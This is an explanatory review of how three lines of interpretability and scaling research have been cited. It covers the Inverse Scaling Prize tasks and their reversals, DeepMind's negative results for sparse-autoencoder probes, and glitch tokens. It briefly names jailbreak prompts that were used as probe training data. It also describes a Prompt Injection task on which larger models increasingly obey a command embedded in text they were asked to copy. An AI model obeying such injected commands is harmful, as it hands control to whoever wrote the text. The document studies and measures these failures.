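Hindsight Neglect came from an anonymous contestant called The Floating Droid. Each prompt starts with ten solved examples. In the first, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. He plays and loses $900, and the answer to whether he made the right decision is no. In the second, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of earning $250. He plays and wins, and the answer is yes.

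The last question has no answer attached. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he plays and earns $5. The expected value of the bet is its average result over many plays:

0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70

David made a bad decision and got lucky, so the intended answer is no. But in all ten examples the good bets won and the bad bets lost, and a model could also have learned to answer yes whenever the player wins, which gives the wrong answer here.

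With two possible answers, guessing scores 50%. All the model families started near that level and fell below it at around 10²² FLOPs. McKenzie and colleagues think the small models found no rule and the larger ones found the wrong one, which would explain how a model could score well below chance.

Some LessWrong readers doubted that the larger models had made a mistake. The examples fit both rules, and most people may judge a bet by how it turned out. The organisers replied that the crowd workers had agreed with the intended answers every time, but accepted that many people would probably get the task "wrong" and that clearer instructions might help. Either way, the larger models had picked up more from the examples than the small ones. It seems a little odd to call this doing worse, although a user who wanted good advice about bets would have got worse advice from the larger models.

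### Testing a larger model

Wei, Tay and Le (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the four Round 1 tasks on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. Training the largest version took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly five times as many as any model in the contest. These are the percentages of correct answers with the contest's own prompts:

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
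|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46 | 21 | 29 | 88 |
| Quote Repetition (later Resisting Correction) | 97 | 86 | 81 | 100 |
| Negation QA (NeQA) | 43 | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Redefine Math (later Redefine) | 82 | 79 | 69 | 48 |

Wei and colleagues call the first two trends U-shaped because performance fell and then recovered. Performance kept falling on Redefine Math and stayed a little below chance on Negation QA.

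Wei and colleagues' first version reported recoveries on three of the four tasks. Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers, objected that they had changed some of the prompts. They had added a solved example to some tasks that originally had none, which is a large hint. For another task they had used fewer examples, although misleading examples were supposed to cause the failure. They reran the tests with the exact prompts, credited Perez for the change, and found recoveries on only two tasks. Perez was then satisfied with the method, and said he found the remaining reversals at least somewhat surprising, given how consistent the declines had been.

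The count changed again when the study expanded to all eleven tasks. A commenter under the Round 2 announcement read the third version as leaving only one task on which PaLM did not reverse the trend, and wrote "I regard this as resolving inverse scaling". But that version also included the caveat that on five of the nine U-shaped tasks scored by accuracy, the largest PaLM often did little better than guessing. In the final version, published at a conference in 2023, four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling, six were U-shaped and one improved with model size throughout. The correction should therefore be cited as carefully as the original claim, because different versions of the paper support different summaries.

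### How much depended on the prompt

Wei and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt's examples show a model how to reason in steps before answering. With this prompting, none of the four Round 1 tasks showed inverse scaling. The largest PaLM scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect and Quote Repetition, 94% on Redefine Math and 85% on Negation QA. It solved seven of the eight parts of Redefine Math, failing only the one that required finding the remainder after dividing multi-digit numbers.

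Since these prompts also differed from the contest's in other ways, Wei and colleagues tested the new format without reasoning. The format alone raised the largest model's score on Negation QA from 40% to 60%. On Redefine Math, it nearly removed the decline with model size, but only because the smallest model's score dropped from 82% to 45%, while the largest model's went from 48% to 45%.

They conclude that "inverse scaling task" is an under-specified term, because performance on the same task can get better or worse with model size depending on the prompt. The contest's results are still accurate for the prompts used, but a careful citation would name the prompt format along with the range of models.

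### What the organisers conceded and maintained

McKenzie and colleagues published their peer-reviewed paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. They accept that performance started to improve on PaLM for seven of the eleven tasks. But they point out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, three of the tasks that Wei and colleagues count as U-shaped.

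This disagreement is mostly about what counts as U-shaped. A score that falls from 90% to 40% and then rises to 45% has turned upward, but a user would still be better off with the small model. The results on Resisting Correction also depended heavily on the dataset. On the Round 1 version, the largest PaLM model scored 100% and the smallest 97%. The contestants then added new kinds of mistakes for Round 2, and on this broader test the larger PaLM models no longer caught up. The two sides also overlapped, since Najoung Kim, one of the organisers, became a co-author of the later versions of the PaLM study.

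The organisers also kept some of their original argument. In several of their experiments, the decline persisted when they added more solved examples to the prompt. For example, extra examples raised the scores of Anthropic's models on Hindsight Neglect at every size, but the larger models still did worse than the smaller ones. Tuning a model to follow instructions made the decline on Resisting Correction steeper, although that task consists of following a simple instruction.

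The organisers' best counterexample to the idea that scale solves every problem is Prompt Injection. Models improved up to about 10²¹ FLOPs, as they learned to copy a sentence, and then got worse, as they learned to obey the command inside it. The paper calls this inverted-U scaling. The Round 2 announcement had called it U-shaped because the organisers were describing loss, which rises as performance gets worse. A reader who remembered only "U-shaped" would think that the largest models had recovered. Since this was the only task scored solely by loss, some of the late decline could reflect growing confidence in wrong answers rather than more wrong answers.

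### GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used the same task as an example of a capability that is hard to predict. Accuracy on it fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to about 100% for GPT-4.

This reversal is weaker evidence about the effect of size alone than the PaLM result. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, and McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether it belonged in the same series as the earlier models or whether the version tested had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a comment on the Round 2 announcement, a reader wondered whether OpenAI had deliberately trained the model not to make such mistakes. The PaLM result avoids most of these problems because the four sizes came from one family and had no such tuning.

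OpenAI gave the organisers GPT-4's results on five other tasks. GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Repetitive Algebra and Into the Unknown, even though larger PaLM models had done worse than smaller ones on Into the Unknown. Its results on Pattern Match Suppression were mixed. On Memo Trap, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model, so at least one of the declines had not yet reversed.

### Beyond the tested range

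Wei and colleagues speculate that easy distractor tasks explain the U shape. A small model can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the distractor task and gets the real one wrong, and a large enough model does the real task.

Suppose a model can do the real task on a share q of the questions and always answers those correctly. On the rest, it does the easy task a share p of the time, which always gives the wrong answer, and otherwise guesses between two options. Its score is then:

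score = q + (1 − q) × (1 − p) / 2

The scores below are invented. In one case the models never learn the real task, so q stays at 0. In the other, q is 0 for the first three models and 0.9 for the fourth.

| Training compute | p | Score if q stays at 0 | Score if q jumps to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0% | 90% |

A researcher who tests only the first three models sees the same steady decline in both cases. A line through those scores would predict −10% for the fourth model, which is impossible, so the trend has to change. But the researcher can't tell from three scores whether it will level off or turn upward.

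The contest's selection process made reversals more likely. Contestants had GPT-3's results when they chose what to submit, so they had little reason to enter a task on which the largest GPT-3 had already recovered. The winners would then tend to include tasks on which performance would start to recover in models slightly larger than those available. A LessWrong commenter made a similar argument after the PaLM results came out. Before those results, another commenter had noticed kinks in many of the Round 1 curves and asked whether larger models would reverse the trend.

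A decline may not reverse. On Prompt Injection, performance improved with scale before it declined, and a researcher who had stopped at 10²¹ FLOPs would have reported ordinary improvement. A trend is good evidence about models within the range of sizes tested, and weaker evidence the further a model is outside that range.

### Careful citations and a broader phrase

The first papers to respond to the Round 1 announcement cited it fairly carefully. Wei and colleagues cite the LessWrong post in their abstract, and say in the next sentence that the tasks had been tested on models of up to 280 billion parameters. They had to state this limit because their argument depended on going beyond it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the prize more broadly, as a search for a metric that gets worse as compute increases. But it does so while presenting a reversal, so few readers would conclude that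 the decline was permanent.

Authors can now cite a refereed paper instead of a forum post, but the range of the original experiment still matters. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, cites McKenzie and colleagues for the claim that some tasks show inverse scaling. Its example is Hindsight Neglect, and it adds that models generally fall below chance at around 10²² FLOPs. The original paper has a similar sentence, but the next one reports that GPT-4 does well on the task and that PaLM shows a strong U shape. A student who saw only the first sentence might naturally assume that all recent models fail at Hindsight Neglect, because the largest GPT-3 had already used about thirty times that much compute in 2020.

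*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses the phrase in another sense, for models that give worse answers when they reason for longer. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, so the comparison is between shorter and longer reasoning by the same model. The contest compared different models, or the same model at different stages of training, so either effect could exist without the other.

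To check directly how the two kinds of decline are related, the 2025 study's researchers also ran nine of the prize tasks on three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and varied how long the models reasoned. Most results improved with longer reasoning or stayed flat, unlike those on the study's own tasks. The researchers infer that the two kinds of decline come from different faulty shortcuts.

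Most of the models were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra at every length of reasoning. The experiment didn't compare models by size, so it can't show what happened to the original trend, but it shows that recent models can now do those two tasks. Even so, the study introduces the prize tasks as revealing failures that "become more pronounced with train-time scale", and it gives no upper limit on that scale.

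## Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the forum post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and that the team would put less work into SAEs. Their main experiment covered one task on one model, so it can't show that SAEs are useless in practice, and they did not claim that it did. But studies of many more tasks also suggest that simpler methods do better, at least when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

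The team had a stake in SAEs because it had trained and released Gemma Scope, a large public set of them. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model to check an SAE against, and researchers had mostly relied on measures such as reconstruction error, whose meaning was already in dispute. Smith and colleagues therefore wanted to test SAEs on a downstream task, meaning one that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, the technique should already make something new possible.

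### Detecting harmful requests

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activation x and computes a score:

score = w·x + b

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. An SAE probe is trained the same way, but on the SAE's coefficients instead of x. It usually uses only k of these coefficients, one per feature.

Smith and colleagues expected SAE probes to do better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use everything in the activation, including accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features might have to rely on concepts such as danger and violence, which should matter in any harmful request.

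They tested this on Gemma 2 9B IT, a Google chat model with 9 billion parameters, using activations from layer 20. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. These prompts kept the label "harmful" even if the model complied.

| | Training distribution | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), an over-refusal benchmark, internal chat data |
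| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role play, a "cocky genius", an adversarial suffix | "Evil confidant", a prompt by Pliny |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words, ignore one instruction | Repeat in capitals, list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The harmless rewrites keep the harmful-looking text but pair it with an innocent task, such as counting its words. A probe that relies only on alarming vocabulary will misclassify them.

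The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 outside the training distribution.

Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. With more features, SAE probes became nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The post shows the scores of these SAE probes only in charts.

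It does give numbers for a related test, in which the team trained a full linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. Using reconstructions lowered AUROC by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. That left an AUROC of about 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts, which means the probe ranked roughly one in 20 pairs of positive and negative examples wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. The SAEs had therefore lost some information that mattered for the task. Smith and colleagues call the reconstruction probes "significantly worse" in their summary and "slightly worse" in the body, so a citing author could find support for either description.

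### Whether the test was fair to SAEs

The SAEs had helped the linear probes by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the best SAE features for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The team noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Without that cleaning, the linear probes would presumably have learned the same accidental patterns and done worse on new data. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the comparison slightly against SAEs.

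Smith and colleagues were also unsure why the SAE probes had failed. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much. The SAEs may have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. They may also have represented accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, so that making a probe sparse would not favor the meaningful ones. The researchers guess that several of these explanations apply, and only some of them are faults in SAEs.

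Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, pressed this point in an exchange on X that he copied into the comments. He argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce probes that generalise much better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that he would have been happy if the SAE probes had come a close second, but that such a large gap implied a failure to find the right concepts. Marks's objection is a good reason not to use the result to judge how faithfully SAEs describe a model. It is a weaker defence of SAEs as tools, because a developer who wanted to detect harmful requests should still have used the linear probe.

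The post also reports smaller experiments on training SAEs. Training them from scratch on chat data worked about as well as fine-tuning existing ones. Features that are active on many tokens often seem uninterpretable, and a new penalty removed most of them while slightly increasing reconstruction error, but the team did not test the resulting SAEs on probing or steering. The team recommended weighting interpretability scores by how often each feature is active, because otherwise an SAE with many interpretable but rarely active features could score well.

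### A result, a generalisation and a decision

A paper could cite the post for three claims: that SAE probes underperformed on this task, that SAEs are not useful for practical tasks, or that the team chose to work on other things.

The data support the claim that SAE probes performed worse on this task. However, the data come from one concept, one model and one family of SAEs, and Smith and colleagues say they can't confidently extrapolate to all cases where the test data differ from the training data.

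Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" any time soon. They explicitly rejected the stronger claim that SAEs are useless for practical tasks, which the data do not support. They expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations, and had just used them to debug a dataset. They called their own probing results disheartening but not enough alone to justify a change of direction, so they also relied on other groups' failures with SAEs and on how few convincing successes there had been after so much investment. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that researchers had been trying the right tasks, and Marks thought they had often chosen badly.

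The post is the best source for the team's decision to work on other things, but a research group might sensibly make that decision even if SAEs worked quite well, because another project looked more promising. Smith and colleagues also limited the decision to "the moment" and said they might return to SAEs. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who both co-wrote the post, later co-wrote *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which presents a toolkit for analysing text with SAEs.

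### Tests with more than a hundred concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test of SAE probes. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

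Their comparison simulates a practitioner's choice between methods. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and then measured its score on separate test data. They did this once with five kinds of ordinary probe and again with SAE probes added. In the second round, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score because the method with the best validation score is sometimes worse on new data.

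They then looked for harder conditions in which SAEs might help. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and randomly flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. SAE probes also did worse overall on eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but it did not respond to the French phrase at all, and its AUROC was only 0.64 after translation into French.

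One experiment shows how a weak baseline can make a method look successful. SAE probes that used only the last token of each prompt beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use every token, the win rate rose to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. Once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In their forum summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say this happened repeatedly, and that they had "really wanted SAEs to win". They also describe the results as "substantially more negative" than those in a forum post they had published a few months earlier.

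Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection. Steering means changing a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept. They used 500 concepts for each of four settings, covering two layers each in two sizes of Gemma 2. Another model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that failed completely on any of them got 0. The averages include these:

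| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples closed about 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and the linear probe. Much of the SAE's poor detection score therefore came from misleading feature labels, which a language model had written. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Better selection didn't improve steering, however. Asking the model to mention the concept worked best for steering, and the linear probe steered worse than the SAE, though it had easily beaten the SAE at detection.

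These studies make the general negative claim more plausible than the DeepMind experiment does alone, but they are not fully independent of it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the post and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. All three projects also relied mainly on Gemma Scope, so a weakness specific to those SAEs would affect all of them, although Kantamneni and colleagues' results on Llama make this less of a worry for probing.

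In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal on steering published in May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report that SAEs can perform almost as well as LoRA on AxBench if labelled data help to select and name the features. LoRA was well behind prompting in Wu and colleagues' results, so matching it would not make SAEs the best method. Relying on labelled data also gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which is that they find features without it. Still, their result is evidence against treating the low AxBench score as a fixed property of SAEs.

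### Looking for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results all concern tasks in which the researcher chooses a concept in advance and uses the method to detect it or steer with it, such as checking whether a headline mentions a protest. In discovery tasks, the researcher doesn't know which concept matters and uses the method to find candidates, for example when studying what makes people click on headlines.

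The DeepMind team explains the difference partly by noting that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a probe on the activation starts with an advantage. But a researcher has to choose a concept before training a probe, whereas an SAE provides a list of candidate concepts to search without requiring that choice.

Their main evidence comes from a method for generating hypotheses from large collections of text. An SAE finds features in the texts, a statistical test picks those that predict an outcome such as clicks, and a language model describes them. Peng and colleagues report that the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older text-analysis methods, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The same five people developed the method and wrote the position paper, so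 a replication by another group would be useful.

An unreliable feature does less harm when an SAE is used for discovery, because researchers can check the hypothesis it suggests without the SAE. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested GPT-2 small on identifying which person in a sentence receives an object. The study looked for SAE features that separated failures from successes on 300 prompts. One feature differed strongly between the two groups, but switching it off did not restore accuracy, and a different feature ranked first when the study repeated the analysis with other random seeds. A plain classifier on the activations predicted failure just as well as the top 100 SAE features did. The checks did support a simpler finding, that changing the word for the object could shift accuracy by more than 80 percentage points.

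Other results suggest that SAEs may miss many features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. If SAEs perform similarly on real activations, an SAE's list of concepts could be useful and still omit most of what a researcher hoped to find.

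The toolkit that Smith and Nanda co-wrote also had mixed results when used to search for chatbot prompts matching a description. For prompts that mix languages, the SAE scored 0.810 and a baseline using OpenAI's technology scored 0.235. For requests to write fiction, the SAE scored 0.110 and the baseline 0.719. These differences are among the largest in each direction, so they are a poor guide to the average, but they show how much the results can depend on the concept.

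### What later papers take from the post

Peng and colleagues cite the DeepMind post mainly for the team's decision to deprioritise SAEs. They describe AxBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, then write that the team announced the decision "in response to this research". This attributed citation is accurate about the decision, but it leaves out the team's own experiment, which was one of the reasons for it, and the team's statement that the change was for the moment.

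Peng and colleagues cite the post again as an example of the "considerable debate" over whether SAEs are useful. The three grades fit this citation poorly, because the sentence claims only that people disagree. For the negative evidence, they cite the two larger studies and say that SAEs failed to beat simple baselines at detecting concepts and steering models. That citation is scoped to the tasks but omits the models.

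The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* goes further, stating without qualification that a growing number of negative results on downstream tasks "casts doubt on whether SAEs recover meaningful features". The paper's reference list includes the DeepMind post. Marks had disputed the inference from poor task performance to poor features. The study then tests feature recovery directly on artificial data, so its conclusion doesn't depend on that inference.

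Jørgensen and Hansen cite AxBench more carefully. They write that SAEs "did not seem to live up to their original hype" because of poor steering compared with simple baselines. They limit this claim to a named benchmark and task, and later in the paper they challenge the result.

One scoped citation in the DeepMind post is wrong. Smith and colleagues write that Kantamneni and colleagues found an advantage for SAE probes only when labels were highly corrupted, or possibly when data were scarce, but the published paper reports no meaningful average improvement in either condition. Smith and colleagues may have been thinking of the earlier, more positive results. The error makes SAEs look slightly better than the evidence supports.

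None of these sentences says outright that SAEs are useless. The broadest wording is in the post's own title, which refers to negative results on "downstream tasks", although the main experiment covered only one. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) lists the post as "Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks", keeping the general-sounding result but omitting the decision to deprioritise SAE research. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) still cites Peng and colleagues' paper by its original title, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". The later version drops the second half of that title and says that SAEs may have potential for known concepts too.

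### Whether the team's standing explains the citations

Papers may cite the post because of who wrote it. Peng and colleagues' first citation fits this explanation, since few readers would care that an unknown group had stopped working on SAEs. The change of direction was newsworthy because it came from the team behind Gemma Scope, which had reason to hope for positive results.

But the same citation has an ordinary explanation. The post was the only first-hand source for the decision, and Peng and colleagues had two larger studies to cite for the evidence, one of them from a peer-reviewed conference. The post's reception on the forums is also inconclusive. The LessWrong moderator who curated it praised its negative results, its account of the team's change of view and its calibration, without mentioning the team's reputation. On the Alignment Forum's page of *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*,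 the post has 58 points, compared with 36 and 40 for the two versions of the team's first update. Much the same people wrote all of these, so their standing can't account for the difference, though this comparison is of forum points, not citations.

The available evidence therefore can't show whether papers cite the post as they do because of the team's standing or because of its data. A fair test would compare its citations with those of similar negative results from less prominent groups, published at about the same time and with equally broad titles.

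## Glitch tokens: a forum discovery tested across many models

In February 2023, two researchers in an AI safety training programme posted *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), which listed strings that OpenAI's models could not repeat, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". They suggested that the models had hardly seen these strings, now called glitch tokens, in training. Later researchers found such tokens in every model they examined, and confirmed the explanation in a model whose training data they could count. Rumbelow and Watkins also claimed that the tokens lie near the centre of the space in which a model represents its vocabulary, but this was not true of one of the first three models they tried.

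### How a token can miss training

A tokeniser splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. Most developers build one with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Developers usually build the tokeniser first, from a smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on, and the two may not match. Suppose the smaller collection includes a game's log files, in which the username "Zubo42" appears 50,000 times. The tokeniser may merge the whole name into one token. If the developers then leave the log files out of the training text, that token may never appear in training. The model represents each token by a vector called an embedding, and it learns useful vectors only for tokens that appear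 in the training text.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" probably arose this way. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, a reader traced it and several other tokens to a leaderboard for r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one comment at a time. Some members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of numbers. Other readers guessed that OpenAI had built its tokeniser on text that included these comments and then filtered them out of the training text.

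OpenAI had not released the data that would settle this, but *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) checked a similar case in StarCoder2, a code-writing model whose developers had published its tokeniser's training data. Several of StarCoder2's long, useless tokens came from a single document that repeated a run of mock Latin to illustrate long variable names in Java. Others came from one file of Wordle solutions. Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" because it was an intermediate step in forming " TheNitromeFan".

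### From clusters to a list of strange tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens while developing a method for generating prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. As part of this work, they sorted token embeddings with k-means, which divides points into groups around average positions. They looked up the token nearest the middle of each group, expecting a typical member, but kept getting the same few odd strings, whatever the group was about. Many of these were among the tokens closest to the average of the entire vocabulary. They found no explanation in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute".

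They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and used a pattern-matching program to discard those it repeated successfully. They gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to repeat 374 of them correctly. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The second group was mostly word endings such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

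When prompts contained glitch tokens, davinci-instruct-beta's responses included claims that it had not heard, substituted words, spelled-out nonsense and insults. When prompted to repeat " petertodd", it produced a complaint, spelled out in hyphenated capitals, that the world was mad and unfair.

The pair chose such examples from thousands of outputs, which they generated with twelve rewordings of one request. In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they call the search "somewhat ad hoc" and their definition of weirdness "somewhat fuzzy". A commenter found that ChatGPT had no trouble with "天", an ordinary Chinese character on the list. Another commenter reproduced the substitutions and the abrupt endings, but not the insults or the ominous replies, and wasn't sure which model had produced them.

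The follow-up also contains a controlled test. Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models a few examples of a string followed by the same string, then gave them either one of 85 strange tokens, one of 100 English words or one of 100 nonsense strings. These are the percentages that each model repeated correctly:

| Model | Strange tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21 | 82 | 89 |
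| GPT-2 XL | 51 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 20 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-J is an independent model that uses GPT-2's tokeniser. The nonsense strings are a good control because, as whole strings, they are just as unfamiliar as the glitch tokens, but the tokeniser splits them into pieces the model was trained on. The models therefore had trouble with particular tokens, not with odd text in general.

The most dramatic interpretations held up less well. One commenter told a later GPT-3 model that the strange tokens were a coded language and asked for a sentence in it. The model replied with a speech by "a powerful being". Someone then sent the same prompt without the list of tokens, and the model wrote a very similar speech about a sentient being striving to fulfil its purpose. The rest of the prompt was evidently enough to produce this kind of speech.

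The post also reported that many of the tokens made the model's answers vary even at temperature 0, when they should have been identical. The pair guessed that rounding errors were the cause. A commenter replied that OpenAI's models did this on ordinary prompts too.

### The centre of the embedding space

The main text of the original post says that the hypothesis that many of the strange tokens were among those closest to the centre "turned out to be correct". A footnote adds that in GPT-2 XL they tend to be as far from the centre as possible. The follow-up states more prominently that the claim held for GPT-2 small and GPT-J, but that the opposite held for GPT-2 XL. An author who quoted only the main text of the original post would omit an exception that the discoverers had already reported.

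If a token's output vector did lie at the centre, this would explain why the model never produces the token at temperature 0, whatever the prompt. A token's score is its output vector times the final activation, so a vector that is the average of all the others gets the average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest score. A forum follow-up, *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions*, examined this geometry and concluded that it was one step towards an explanation, since it did not cover some of the weird tokens.

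A commenter also questioned whether a pattern in GPT-2's embedding matrix would apply to GPT-3, the model that had produced the strangest replies. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so it uses one matrix both to read tokens and to score them, but the commenter believed that GPT-3 uses two. However, GPT-J also uses two, and its strange tokens were close to the centre of the input matrix.

Being close to the centre doesn't identify glitch tokens very precisely either. *Mapping the semantic void*, a sequel that examined a 4,096-dimensional space (the size of GPT-J's embeddings), counted about 1,000 tokens unusually near the centre, several times the number on the original list.

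A reader's list of the 1,000 tokens nearest the centre in Meta's Llama may only appear to contradict the original claim. The list began with ordinary brackets, letters and digits, but Land and Bartolo point out that Llama 2's vocabulary contains spare tokens for many ordinary characters, which the tokeniser never uses because each character also has a normal token. If the list consisted of these spares, Llama fits the claim quite well.

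Weaker versions of the geometric claim have lasted longer. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that glitch tokens tend to form a few clusters of their own, and later researchers have built detection methods on this. Rumbelow and Watkins also tried and dropped the idea that glitch tokens have the shortest embeddings, but short embeddings turned out to be a useful sign in many later models with separate input and output matrices.

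### Measuring how little a model has seen

Land and Bartolo, both at the AI company Cohere, wanted a method that would work automatically on any model with public weights. They call glitch tokens "under-trained" and use one of two signs to find candidates, depending on whether the model's input and output embeddings share the same weights.

For models with separate input and output matrices, they measure the length of each input vector. Text that lacks a token provides no training signal for that token's input vector, but many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If each step multiplied the vector by 0.9999, an unused token's vector would fall below 1% of its original length after 50,000 steps. The vectors of frequent tokens don't shrink this way because training keeps adjusting them.

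With tied embeddings, the unused tokens also receive updates, since training lowers the score of every token that isn't the right answer. All of them receive much the same push, so they end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and compute each token's cosine distance from it:

distance = 1 − (w·u) / (|w| |u|)

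If u is (1, 0), a token at (3, 0.3) has a distance of about 0.005 and is a strong candidate, while a token at (1, 2) has a distance of about 0.55. The distance depends on direction, not on closeness to a centre, so the method can work on GPT-2 XL, where the original claim failed.

They then tested the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious, using repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to output a normal token. A candidate counted as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in all of them. They did this for 24 models, including these:

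| Model | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

Such tokens therefore exist in many models besides OpenAI's. Land and Bartolo give a typical range of 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, though the table includes values above and below that range. The pattern across models also supports the explanation. GPT-NeoX has very few such tokens, and its developers trained the tokeniser and the model on the same dataset. Models whose developers borrowed a large tokeniser and trained on different text have many more.

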